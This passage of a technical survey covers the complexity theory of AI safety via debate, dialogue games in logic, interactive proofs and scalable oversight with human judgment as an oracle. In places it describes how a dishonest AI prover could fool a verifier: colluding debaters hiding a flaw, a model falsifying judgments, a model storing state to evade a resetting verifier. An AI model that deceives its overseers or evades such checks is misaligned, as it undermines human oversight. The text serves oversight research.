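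Each swap makes the verifier's message longer, so the trick can reduce the exchange to two messages only when the number of rounds is fixed. Babai conjectured that polynomially many messages could also be reduced to two. Mathematicians later proved that polynomially many messages reach PSPACE. Two messages stay within Π₂, so his conjecture would imply that PSPACE equals Π₂ and the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

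This swap doesn't work for debates, because it relies on almost every possible coin toss exposing a false message, and Bob may have only one reply that exposes it. For example, suppose Alice claims that a circuit that always outputs 0 is equivalent to one that outputs 1 only when all 100 of its input bits are 1. A verifier who tried a million random inputs would almost certainly see no difference, but Bob can name the one input where the circuits differ.

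Extra rounds add no power when there is only one prover and the verifier uses no randomness. Lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens show that such a pair can only solve problems in NP, however many polynomially long rounds they play. The prover can predict every question, so it can write out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over as a witness.

### Debates of exponential length

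If a debate can run for exponentially many statements, a line of play no longer fits in polynomial memory, so the search that keeps shorter debates within PSPACE doesn't work. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's theorem about alternating machines with polynomial memory implies that these longer debates, with a polynomial-memory judge, can settle exactly the problems in EXP.

Deciding whether Alice can force a win in such a game is always in EXP. Each position fits in polynomial memory, so there are at most exponentially many, and a program can list them all in a table. The program first marks the positions where Alice has already won. It then marks each position where it is Alice's turn and she can move to a marked position, and each where it is Bob's turn and all his moves lead to marked positions. It repeats this step until nothing changes. Alice can force a win exactly when the starting position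 is marked.

For the other direction, suppose a program runs for 2^100 steps and uses about as many memory cells. The halving debate fails because a snapshot of the memory would be too long for Alice to write out. Instead, she claims that one particular cell holds "yes" at the last step. On a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, the content of a cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. Alice states what those three cells held, the judge checks that they would produce the content she claimed, and Bob picks the one he thinks is wrong. They repeat this for the cell Bob picked, going back one step each time, until they reach the input, which the judge can look up.

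If Alice's first claim was false, at least one of her three cells is wrong in each round, so Bob can trace the error back to the start of the computation. The judge only needs to remember one cell, one step number and one claimed content. The debate takes about 2^100 rounds.

A game's complexity depends on both its length and whether the player has an opponent. *Constraint Logic* presents many versions of one simple kind of game and lists the natural complexity of each. A one-player puzzle is in NP if its length is polynomial and in PSPACE if its length has no polynomial bound. For two-player games, the classes are PSPACE and EXP, respectively.

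### Go and the rule that ends the game

Irving and colleagues list "turn limited Go" among the problems that debate can solve, and the turn limit is essential. On a 19-by-19 board, a finite table could in principle hold a winning strategy. Lichtenstein and Sipser's *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980) therefore considers boards of any size, and proves that deciding who wins from a given position is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

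The proof that Go is PSPACE-hard uses positions that force the players to act out a quantified Boolean formula. A huge group of white stones is almost surrounded, and White can win only if the group escapes through a small gap. The gap leads into a network of narrow passages, where each junction gives one player a choice that corresponds to a "there exists" or "for all" in the formula. Any player who leaves the network loses within a few moves.

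Lichtenstein and Sipser did not claim that Go is in PSPACE, because they could not show that games must end after polynomially many moves. Captures remove stones, so a position can come back. Japanese rules forbid immediate recapture in the simplest case, called a ko, but three kos at once can keep a game going forever. Robson proved in 1983 that Go under these rules is EXP-complete.

The Chinese rules of Go forbid repeating any earlier position. This makes every game finite, but it can make a game harder to solve. Whether a move is legal depends on the whole history, which may be exponentially long, so a table of positions is no longer enough. Such games naturally fall in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

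| Rule | Chess and checkers | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial limit on length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Positions may repeat | EXP-complete | EXP-complete (Japanese rules) |
| No position may repeat | EXPSPACE-complete | Open (Chinese rules) |

The last entry has been open for more than 40 years. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) proves that a version of it is EXPSPACE-complete. In this version, the players receive the position and a small circuit that reports whether any given position has already occurred. The paper describes this circuit as a "judge" that rules on whether a move is legal. The proof doesn't cover a position that comes without one.

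In a post to a computer-Go mailing list, Hearn traced some writers' claim that Go is PSPACE-complete to a textbook proof about a modified version of the game that doesn't allow exponentially long play.

How sure we can be that a fast judge needs help also depends on the complexity class. Demaine and Hearn note in *Playing Games with Algorithms* that EXP-completeness is one of the few true lower bounds in complexity theory, so a fast judge certainly needs help with Go under Japanese rules. For turn-limited Go, the claim assumes that P is smaller than PSPACE, which is believed but not proven.

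A limit on turns can also leave a question unresolved. Professional Go games rarely pass 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial games that last more than 10^47 moves. Suppose a debate may have only 100 moves, and Alice says the game will take too long to settle. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold on. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he shows she was wrong. If he can't, she has justified her claim of ignorance.

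Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that answer. They warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know. People could notice if debaters claimed this too often. They might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but didn't, if the opponent couldn't prove it.

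## How do the dialogue games of logicians relate to the debate game?

Logicians have used two-player games of argument to define truth and proof since the late 1950s. In these games, as in debate, one player defends a claim, the other challenges it, and the claim stands if the defender can win against every possible challenge. "AI safety via debate" cites none of the logicians who developed these games, such as Paul Lorenzen, Kuno Lorenz, Jaakko Hintikka and Walter Felscher. The logicians' games came first and have a similar structure, but as far as the paper shows, they did not influence debate.

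### Medieval obligations

Several medieval texts describe a form of debate called *obligationes* between an Opponent and a Respondent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, the two first agreed on a statement, usually a false one. The Respondent had to answer questions as if it were true, without contradicting himself unnecessarily, while the Opponent tried to force him into a contradiction. A liar in the debate game is under the same pressure to be consistent. But a Respondent who avoided contradiction gave no evidence that the statement was true, since both players usually knew it was false.

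The medieval textbooks gave guidelines based on sound reasoning, and teachers were free to find new ones. For this reason *Logic and Games* does not count obligations as games in the modern sense, although the historian of logic Catarina Dutilh Novaes has argued that they come remarkably close.

### Lorenzen's attacks and defences

Lorenzen proposed the first modern dialogue games in 1958 and developed them with Lorenz. A proponent asserts a formula and an opponent attacks it. Here Alice will be the proponent and Bob the opponent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* lists how a player can attack and defend each kind of claim:

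| Claim | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Pick one of the two | Assert the one the attacker picked |
| A or B | Ask which | Pick one and assert it |
| If A then B | Assert A | Assert B |
| Not A | Assert A | None |
| Every x has property A | Name an object t | Assert that t has A |
| Some x has property A | Ask for an example | Name an object t and assert that it has A |

In a dialogue game, the same rules apply to both players. The attacker chooses at "and" and "every", and the defender at "or" and "some". Debate divides the choices the same way, with Bob choosing at "for all" and Alice at "there exists".

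Nobody in this game knows which basic statements are true. Alice may assert a basic statement, meaning one without logical words, only if Bob has already asserted it. If she claims "if A then A", for example, Bob has to attack by asserting A, and she then defends by repeating it. Bob has no move left, so he loses. Because Alice can rely only on what Bob has conceded, her success depends on the logical form of her claim, not on facts about the world.

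### Playing out "A or not A"

One set of rules for dialogue games gives intuitionistic logic, in which a person may assert something only if they can prove it. Asserting "A or not A" then requires a proof of A or a proof that A is impossible. For an unsolved mathematical problem, we may have neither proof, so intuitionists don't accept "A or not A" as a general law.

The intuitionistic rules restrict defences. A player may answer only the latest attack that is still open, and may answer it only once. If A is a basic statement, the game can go only one way:

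| Move | Player | Statement | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice | A or not A | Opening claim |
| 1 | Bob | Which? | Attacks move 0 |
| 2 | Alice | Not A | Answers move 1 |
| 3 | Bob | A | Attacks move 2 |

Alice cannot choose A at move 2, because Bob has not asserted it yet. Bob wins after move 3 because Alice has no legal move left. An attack on "not A" has no defence, A has no parts for her to attack, and she has already answered move 1.

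To get classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, we only need to let Alice answer an earlier attack again. At move 4 she can then answer Bob's "Which?" a second time with "A", which he has just asserted, and she wins. Debate is closer to the intuitionistic version in this respect, since a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii concedes.

### Winning strategies as proofs

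Lorenzen's tradition calls a formula valid only if Alice has a winning strategy, because she can win a single game even when the formula isn't valid. Suppose she asserts "A and (if A then A)". If Bob asks for the second half, she wins. If he asks for the first half, she loses immediately, because he has not asserted A.

Lorenz claimed that Alice has a winning strategy exactly when intuitionistic logic proves the formula. *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games* (2013) reports that his proof had gaps, which later authors tried to fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) credits Felscher with the first correct and complete proof, in 1985. Felscher gave algorithms that convert any winning strategy into a proof in the sequent calculus, a standard system for writing formal proofs, and any such proof into a winning strategy.

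A larger example shows why a winning strategy matches a proof. Alice claims "if (not A or B), then (if A then B)". Bob attacks by granting "not A or B". Alice answers "if A then B", and Bob attacks that by granting A. She then asks him to choose one half of "not A or B". If he chooses "not A", she attacks it by asserting A, which he has already granted, and he has no defence. If he chooses "B", she repeats it to answer his attack on "if A then B". Her strategy covers both replies, as a proof by cases would. The transcript of a single game, like that of a debate, contains only one of the cases.

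Later work has used this correspondence. *Dialogues for proof search* (2014) introduced Kuno, a program that proves theorems of intuitionistic logic by searching for winning strategies. *Completeness Theorems for First-Order Logic Analysed in Constructive Type Theory (Extended Version)* (2020) showed that winning strategies correspond one to one with formal proofs in a suitable system.

Lorenzen's further claim that his games justified the logics they described is harder to defend. Felscher's theorem relates the rules to intuitionistic logic, but slightly changing them gives classical logic, so the game alone cannot show which logic is right. *Logic and Games* adds that Lorenzen never explained what a player achieves by winning. He called moves "attacks" even when they look more like help, as when an examiner picks which half of "A and B" a student should prove.

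In debate, the reward gives each player a reason to win, but a judge who makes mistakes may reward a liar, because the right answer doesn't depend on who wins. Lorenzen's game doesn't have this problem, because he defines a formula as valid when Alice can always win.

### Hintikka's games about truth

Hintikka's games test whether a sentence is true in a given model, which specifies a set of objects and which basic statements about them are true. He presented the games in his John Locke Lectures at Oxford, which Hodges (2010), in *Four paradigms for logical games*, dates to 1964. Alice argues that the sentence is true and Bob argues that it is false. Alice chooses at "or" and "some", Bob chooses at "and" and "every", and they swap roles at "not". Each choice leaves a shorter sentence, until the players reach a basic statement that is true or false in the model. Alice has a winning strategy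 exactly when the original sentence is true in the model.

Saarinen (1981), in *Dialogue Semantics Versus Game-Theoretical Semantics*, compares the two approaches using "A or not A". In Hintikka's game, Alice can win in every model by choosing "A" where A is true and "not A" where it is false. Lorenzen's players have no model, so Alice needs a strategy that doesn't depend on whether A is true.

The table shows who can force a win in each game. The last column uses a model in which A is true and B is false.

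| Claim | Lorenzen, intuitionistic rules | Lorenzen, classical rules | Hintikka, in this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Bob | Bob | Alice |
| A or not A | Bob | Alice | Alice |
| If A then A | Alice | Alice | Alice |

Hintikka called Lorenzen's dialogues "parlour games" because nothing outside language enters them. Saarinen largely agrees, though he doesn't consider this a defect in a theory of proof. He notes that to verify that some UCLA linebacker weighs over 250 pounds, someone has to produce such a person. Debate also needs contact with the world. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

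The quantified-formula game from earlier is a Hintikka game whose model contains only two objects, 0 and 1. In Hintikka's version, the players continue after setting the variables. With x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 in the earlier example, Bob would pick one of the three bracketed conditions, perhaps "not y or not z". Alice would then pick "not z", which is true, and win. In debate, the judge checks all three conditions instead, since a fast program can do so.

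Hintikka games don't have debate's polynomial limits on statements and judging, so a game with a single move can settle a question that no program can answer in general. Suppose Alice claims that a certain program will eventually halt. She names a number of steps and wins if the program has halted by then. She has a winning strategy exactly when the program halts, but the number may be too long for anyone to read.

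Hintikka later studied games in which a player does not know all of the earlier moves. Suppose Bob picks 0 or 1, and Alice must then pick one without seeing his choice. She wins if they match. Neither player has a winning strategy, because any choice by one loses to some choice by the other. One side is guaranteed to have a winning strategy only when both players see every move.

### How hard these games are to solve

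Richard Statman proved in 1979 that deciding whether intuitionistic logic proves a formula without quantifiers is PSPACE-complete. By Felscher's theorem, it is equally hard to decide whether Alice can win Lorenzen's intuitionistic game on that formula. The proof that the problem is this hard relies on translating quantified Boolean formulas into intuitionistic ones, so that the dialogue reproduces the players' choices. Let F stand for the rest of the formula:

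| Quantified formula | Intuitionistic version | Who sets x |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x F | If (x or not x), then F | Bob |
| ∃x F | (If x then F) or (if not x then F) | Alice |

In the "for all" case, Bob attacks by granting "x or not x". Alice asks him which, and his reply sets x. In the "there exists" case, Bob asks Alice which half she will defend, and her reply sets x. The game then continues with F. Since the "there exists" version contains F twice, translating repeatedly would make the formula exponentially long. The full proof avoids this by using a new letter to stand for each repeated part.

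This translation works only because Alice cannot change her answer. Under the classical rules, she could defend "if x then F" until Bob granted x, then go back and defend "if not x then F" until he granted "not x". She could then use x to attack "not x" and win, even if F were false. For formulas without quantifiers, deciding validity in classical logic is only co-NP-complete. Bob can refute an invalid formula in one statement by listing truth values that make it false.

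A polynomial-length debate can therefore settle whether an intuitionistic formula of this kind is valid, but Lorenzen's own game need not be that short. Alice may repeat her attacks, and under Felscher's rules a game can go on forever. Other versions prevent this by having each player choose in advance how many times they may repeat a move. When formulas contain "every" and "some", no program can decide in all cases whether Alice has a winning strategy, and neither can a debate with a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial limit on its length.

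Computer scientists have also studied disputes over argument graphs, in which each point is an argument and each arrow means one argument attacks another. In the holiday example, "Bali" attacks "Alaska", the passport problem attacks "Bali", and the expedited service attacks the passport problem. A set of arguments is defensible if none of its members attack each other and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of them. Here the largest defensible set contains "Bali" and the expedited service. It excludes "Alaska" because the only defence of "Alaska" is the passport problem, which the expedited service attacks, and nothing attacks the expedited service.

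Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres showed in 1996 that deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one defensible set is NP-complete. Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that deciding whether an argument belongs to every maximal defensible set, meaning one that cannot be enlarged and remain defensible, is complete for Π₂, the class of problems decided by two-statement debates that Bob opens. Bob names a defensible set that omits the argument and claims that the set is maximal. Alice refutes him by naming a larger defensible set that contains his. The judge can check both sets quickly.

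Two statements are enough because the graph lists every argument, so a player can write out a complete position in one statement. In a debate, nobody lists the arguments in advance, and a complete defence may be far too long to write out this way.

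## If a single untrusted prover can reach PSPACE, what is the second debater for?

A single AI system can convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge trusts nothing the system says. Complexity theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. Debate uses two systems to reach the same class. The second becomes necessary when the answer depends on something nobody can write out as a formula, such as a person's judgment.

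### Completeness and soundness

László Babai and, separately, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff invented interactive proofs in 1985. In these proofs, a fast verifier that can toss coins questions a prover with unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the two standard conditions for such a system. Completeness means that if the claim is true, some honest prover always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small probability. Soundness must hold even if the prover knows exactly how the verifier works, as long as it can't predict the verifier's coin flips. If the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3 in one run, the probability that it accepts in 20 out of 20 runs with fresh coin flips is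 less than one in three billion.

For several years, interactive proofs seemed much weaker than PSPACE. Fortnow recounts in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Michael Sipser built an oracle in 1986 relative to which some co-NP problem has no interactive proof. They conjectured that some co-NP problems have none even without an oracle. In 1989 Noam Nisan found a proof system with several provers that got around a similar oracle result. Carsten Lund, Fortnow and Howard Karloff combined its ideas with their own techniques to show that every problem in co-NP has an interactive proof with a single prover, which refuted the conjecture. Adi Shamir then extended the method to all of PSPACE.

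Interactive proofs can't solve problems outside PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory can work out the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier, by trying every message the prover could send and averaging over the verifier's coin tosses.

### The sum-check protocol

The new method replaced logic with arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions give the right truth values at 0 and 1, and they can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 5.

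The polynomial f(x, y) = x + y − xy is the arithmetic version of "x or y". It equals 0 when x and y are both 0, and 1 for the other three combinations of 0 and 1. The four values sum to 3, which is the number of ways to make "x or y" true. The sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of this total without the verifier adding up the values. This saves no work with four values, but a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 combinations.

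The arithmetic is modulo 7, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 7 matters. So 5 + 3 is 1, and −3 is 4. An honest prover and a verifier might proceed like this:

1. The prover claims that the total is 3.
2. The prover leaves x open, adds up f over the two values of y, and sends the result, X + 1. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 1 and 2, and checks that they add up to 3.
3. The verifier draws a number from 0 to 6 at random and gets 5. Putting X = 5 into the prover's message gives 6, so the prover must now defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 6.
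4. The prover sends f(5, Y), which simplifies to 3Y + 5. The verifier puts in Y = 0 and Y = 1, gets 5 and 1, and checks that they add up to 6.
5. The verifier draws 2. Putting Y = 2 into the last message gives 11, which is 4. The verifier then computes f(5, 2) = 5 + 2 − 10 = −3 for itself. This is also 4, so it accepts.

The verifier evaluated f only once, at x = 5 and y = 2, where the variables have no meaning as true or false.

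### A prover who claims four

If the prover claims that the total is 4, it must send a first message whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The true message, X + 1, doesn't do this, so the prover has to send a different expression of the form aX + b. Two different expressions of this form agree on at most one of the seven possible draws.

The prover could send 2X + 1, which agrees with X + 1 only at X = 0. If the verifier draws 0, the prover escapes detection because the next claim it must defend is true. If the verifier draws 5, the prover's message gives 4, but the true value is 6. The prover must then send a second message whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2Y + 1. This agrees with the true message, 3Y + 5, only at Y = 3. If the verifier draws 2, the prover's message gives 5, but the verifier computes f(5, 2) = 4 and rejects.

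The prover therefore has at most one lucky draw out of seven in each of the two rounds, so it escapes detection with probability at most 2/7. The best strategy succeeds with a slightly lower probability, 13/49 or about 27%, because the prover needs the second lucky draw only if it missed the first.

The verifier must also reject any message that contains X² or a higher power. Otherwise the prover could send an expression that equals 2 at X = 0 and agrees with X + 1 at the other six points. Its values at 0 and 1 add to 4, and the prover would escape detection in the first round with probability 6/7.

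The risk is high in this example only because 7 is so small. Consider a formula with 100 variables and 300 conditions, each containing three variables. Messages may now contain powers up to X^300, so up to 300 values of each random draw could favor the prover. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime just above 2^100, a false count passes all 100 rounds with probability below 30,000/2^100, or about 2 in 10^26. The prover sends about 30,000 numbers of 31 digits each, and computing them honestly may require adding up 2^100 terms.

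In the debate about primes, random choices could not replace Bob, because Alice could hide her whole error in one half at each split. In the sum-check protocol, the prover can't confine its error this way, because an expression that is wrong at 0 or 1 is also wrong at almost every other point. A random draw therefore almost always finds an error, so coin tosses can replace Bob.

### From counting to quantified formulas

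Counting the solutions of a formula is not known to be as hard as every problem in PSPACE, so Shamir also had to handle "there exists" and "for all". Let F be the arithmetic version of a formula, and let F(0) and F(1) be its values when the quantified variable is set to 0 and 1. Then "for all y" becomes F(0) × F(1), and "there exists x" becomes F(0) + F(1) − F(0) × F(1).

Each multiplication can double the highest power of the other variables. After 100 quantifiers, an expression might contain a variable raised to the power 2^100, and the prover could not write it out in polynomial time. We avoid this by simplifying the expression after each quantifier. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, we can replace any expression in y with one of the form ay + b that has the same values at 0 and 1. Alexander Shen used this simplification to shorten Shamir's proof.

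The formula from the earlier debate, ∃x ∀y ∃z, shows how this works. Its three conditions become (x + y − xy)(y + z − yz)(1 − yz). Removing z with the "there exists" rule gives s − s²y(1 − y), where s stands for x + y − xy. This contains y⁴, but the second term is 0 whenever y is 0 or 1, so the simplified expression is x + y − xy, the same f as before. "For all y" then gives f(x, 0) × f(x, 1) = x × 1 = x, and "there exists x" gives 0 + 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, so the formula is true.

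The prover also has to justify the simplification. Suppose it claims that the simplified expression equals 4 at x = 5 and y = 2. It sends the unsimplified expression with x = 5, which is 2Y⁴ + 2Y² + 6Y + 5 modulo 7. The verifier finds that this equals 5 at Y = 0 and 1 at Y = 1. The simplified expression must therefore be (1 − y) × 5 + y × 1, which at y = 2 equals −3, or 4 modulo 7, as claimed. The verifier then draws a new value of y, and the prover must defend the value of the unsimplified expression there. The number of extra rounds grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, so the conversation still has polynomial length.

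### What each theorem assumes

| | Interactive proof | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it can decide | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Coin tosses | Essential | Unnecessary |
| Final check | Evaluate the formula at numbers other than 0 and 1 | Evaluate the formula at one ordinary assignment |
| Protection against false claims | Works against every prover | Depends on an opponent who can find the flaw and wants to |
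| If the honest system is too weak | The verifier may reject a true claim | The judge may accept a false claim |

The last row matters most for safety. The verifier learns nothing from a failed interactive proof, so an incompetent prover wastes the verifier's time, but an incompetent debater can lead the judge to a wrong answer, as when Bob points to the wrong half in the debate about primes.

Chen and colleagues object that debate also requires the two systems to have equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them to be truthful. The theorem by Irving and colleagues doesn't need to assume truthfulness separately, because under optimal play the debater with the true side wins. But training may not produce optimal players. For example, if both debaters wanted the judge to accept the same false answer, Bob could keep quiet about its flaws. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*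 (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes debate as giving the verifier one of the powerful models as an ally. It also points out that people most need oversight when they don't know whether they can trust any model.

An interactive proof removes this worry, but only if the verifier can carry out the final check.

### Why one prover fails with a black box

A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when every party can consult the same oracle. Suppose that, instead of a formula, the question involves an oracle that answers yes or no for each true-or-false combination of x and y. The sum-check protocol would still end with the verifier needing a value at x = 5 and y = 2, which the oracle doesn't have. Similarly, we can ask a person whether a contract is fair if clause x applies and clause y doesn't, but not what they would think if x were 5.

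The verifier could compute the missing value from the four answers the oracle does give, because f(5, 2) = 4f(0, 0) + 2f(1, 0) + 6f(0, 1) + 3f(1, 1) modulo 7. For "x or y" the four answers are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the sum is 11, which is 4 modulo 7, as before. Changing any one of the answers changes the result, so the verifier needs all four. With 100 variables, it would need 2^100 answers.

A cleverer protocol can't solve this problem in general. Suppose an oracle answers yes or no to every string of 100 bits, and a prover claims that it answers no to all of them. Suppose also that some protocol lets an honest prover convince the verifier whenever this claim is true, and that the verifier can ask the oracle at most a million questions. If the oracle's answer is changed to yes for one string chosen at random, the claim becomes false, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages as before.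 The verifier will notice only if it asks about that string, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^24. Otherwise, it accepts the false claim.

In a debate, Bob names the string, and the judge asks the oracle one question.

Debate still decides all of PSPACE when everyone has an oracle. The halving debate about a long-running program works as before, except that the last step in dispute may be a question to the oracle, which the judge can also ask. Fortnow shows that quantified formulas remain PSPACE-complete if their conditions can include questions to the oracle, and the debaters can play these formulas in the usual way.

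One technicality is how to count the memory a program uses to write its questions to the oracle. If the program could ask exponentially long questions, it could solve problems that no polynomial-length debate could. To avoid this, Fortnow recommends defining PSPACE with an oracle as alternating polynomial time with that oracle. The debate theorem is then true almost by definition, since alternating computation is a game between two players.

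Richard Chang, Benny Chor and colleagues proved that IP = PSPACE also fails for a random oracle, whose answer to each question is decided by a coin toss. With probability one, some PSPACE problems then have no interactive proof. Without an oracle, two cooperating provers who can't communicate do better than one and can prove everything in NEXP, but this theorem doesn't relativise either.

These failures don't cast doubt on the theorems. Fortnow warns against inferring anything about ordinary computation from what happens with a random oracle, and IP = PSPACE shows why, since it is true without the oracle and false with it. Complexity theorists mostly use oracles to find out which proof techniques can't settle a question, but in AI oversight the black box is part of the problem to be solved.

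According to Fortnow, when one prover fails, the verifier is missing the values that the protocol's arithmetic needs at points beyond 0 and 1. He proves that IP = PSPACE holds relative to an oracle that also gives these values. The verifier can then carry out the last step of the protocol by querying the oracle.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of "AI safety via debate", and Simon Marshall argued in 2025 that human judgment resembles an oracle. We can ask a person questions, but we don't have a formula for their answers, and we can't ask them to evaluate a fraction of a statement or raise an opinion to a power. Chen and colleagues quote Irving and Marshall's conclusion that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. By this standard, two competing debaters can reach PSPACE but a single prover can't.

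Irving and Marshall describe this as a heuristic and don't define exactly which results fail to relativise. They add that someone might find a useful method that breaks the rule, which would be welcome because techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. The rule applies only when something like a person does the checking. If a program can check the answer, the verifier can use the methods that need a formula.

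Passing the test doesn't show that a method will work either. An oracle that every party can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machines' own intuition. Both debaters may be unable to tell which of two claims is false, even if a person could check either one.

The argument is also weaker when a neural network replaces the human judge. The network's weights are known, so it can be written as a formula, though a very large one. One prover could in principle convince a verifier that the network would give a particular verdict. That proof wouldn't show that a person would agree with the network.

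### Models that prove their own answers

When a program can check the answer, one prover can be enough. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training a model to answer a question and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound.

A sound verifier gives a different kind of assurance from a test score. A model that scores 90% on algebra questions might be wrong about the one a student has just asked. The student can use the verifier to check that particular answer, because no model can convince it of a wrong answer except with small probability. The model's own accuracy is guaranteed only on average, since training can't ensure that it will find a convincing proof for every question. If the model convinces the verifier of its answer 90% of the time, and the verifier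 accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, then at least 89% of the model's answers are correct.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Answers to this problem have short proofs. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. The verifier can check that 6 divides both numbers. If the model also outputs the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6, the verifier can check that too. Every common divisor of 84 and 30 must then divide 6, so none can be larger.

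Amit and colleagues describe training such a model either on records of conversations that ended with the verifier accepting, or by reinforcement learning with the verifier's decision as the reward. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which many developers now use to train language models, as an implementation of the second method. Their theory covers any problem that has an interactive proof, so in principle it reaches all of PSPACE. But someone has to specify what a correct answer is and write a verifier for it, which no one can do for a question like "Is this contract fair?"

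Another approach is to train the verifier too. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), a prover tries to convince a verifier of some answer, whether or not it is right, and the verifier learns which messages it can rely on. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also distinguishes learned verifiers from hand-written ones like those of Amit and colleagues. A learned verifier can handle questions for which nobody has written a proof system, but it is no longer guaranteed to be sound against every prover.

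### One prover with a person as the oracle

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover system can work for every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by considering only robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose a company has received 10,000 complaints, and a model must answer whether more than half of them describe a breach of contract. According to the people whose judgment the oracle represents, 4,000 do. To justify answering "yes", the model must falsify more than 1,000 judgments. If it writes down all 10,000 judgments and a verifier asks people about 100 of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is at most 0.9^100, which is less than 1 in 30,000.

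The prover must commit to its list of judgments before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could tell the truth about those 100 and lie about the rest. Sending the whole list would take too long for a large computation, so in one of Chen and colleagues' protocols the prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It then uses an existing proof system to show that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed answer. The verifier picks judgments for the prover to reveal and checks them with the oracle.

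Because it relies on the fingerprint, this protocol is secure only against provers without enough computing power to find two lists with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work in that version grows with the number of judgments and the depth of the computation.

In a third protocol, the verifier asks the oracle only one question, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree. This condition resembles Fortnow's, because the verifier asks its question at a random point, which usually isn't an ordinary input. A database such as a copy of the web can be turned into such a polynomial, but a person can't answer questions at these points.

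Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with a reset, which is possible only because the prover is a computer program. The verifier saves the model's state after the model has worked out all its judgments, asks for one judgment, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first question, because the restored state contains no record of that question. This protects the verifier even against provers with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

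After a preparatory step that reads the whole computation once, the verifier's work depends only on the lengths of the input and output and on how robust the computation is. Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that made up to 67 million queries to an image classifier of the same kind as the judge in Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. The verifier typically needed only about 76 queries. For computations with about seven million queries or more, it took less computing time than running the whole computation, and for the largest it took one-eighth of the time. Needing fewer queries matters more if the oracle is a person, but the experiment doesn't show how many questions for people are robust.

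Chen and colleagues require a computation to be robust for every input, which rules out a simple majority vote because one judgment can decide a close vote. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input at hand. Both groups treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a person who makes mistakes while checking.

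Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes, but it may not help against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. Their example is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose it has 10,000 passages, only one is bad, and three people judge each passage. The prover can hide the bad passage by falsifying two of the 30,000 judgments. A verifier would have to check a large share of the judgments to have a good chance of finding a false one.

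A second debater, Bob, could settle the same question by identifying the bad passage, so people would have to read only that one. This works only if Bob notices the passage and has a reason to point it out.

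## What can competing provers decide when they keep secrets or cannot coordinate their answers?

In the debates described so far, each debater sees everything the other tells the judge. If the judge questions them separately instead, they can settle every problem in EXP. If the debater arguing for "yes" also forgets its earlier answers, they can settle every problem in NEXP. Complexity theorists proved this in the 1990s for refereed games, in which a polynomial-time referee questions two competing provers and names the winner. Cross-examination later applied the same idea to AI safety via debate by questioning fresh copies of a debater.

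### Two lawyers and a judge

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, imagined a busy judge hearing two lawyers who know all the facts of a case. One wants the judge to learn the facts and the other wants to mislead the judge, who doesn't know which is which. If at least one lawyer is truthful and both have unlimited computing power, a fast judge can decide every problem in PSPACE without using randomness. The judge asks both lawyers who wins a certain board game and, if they disagree, has them play it against each other.

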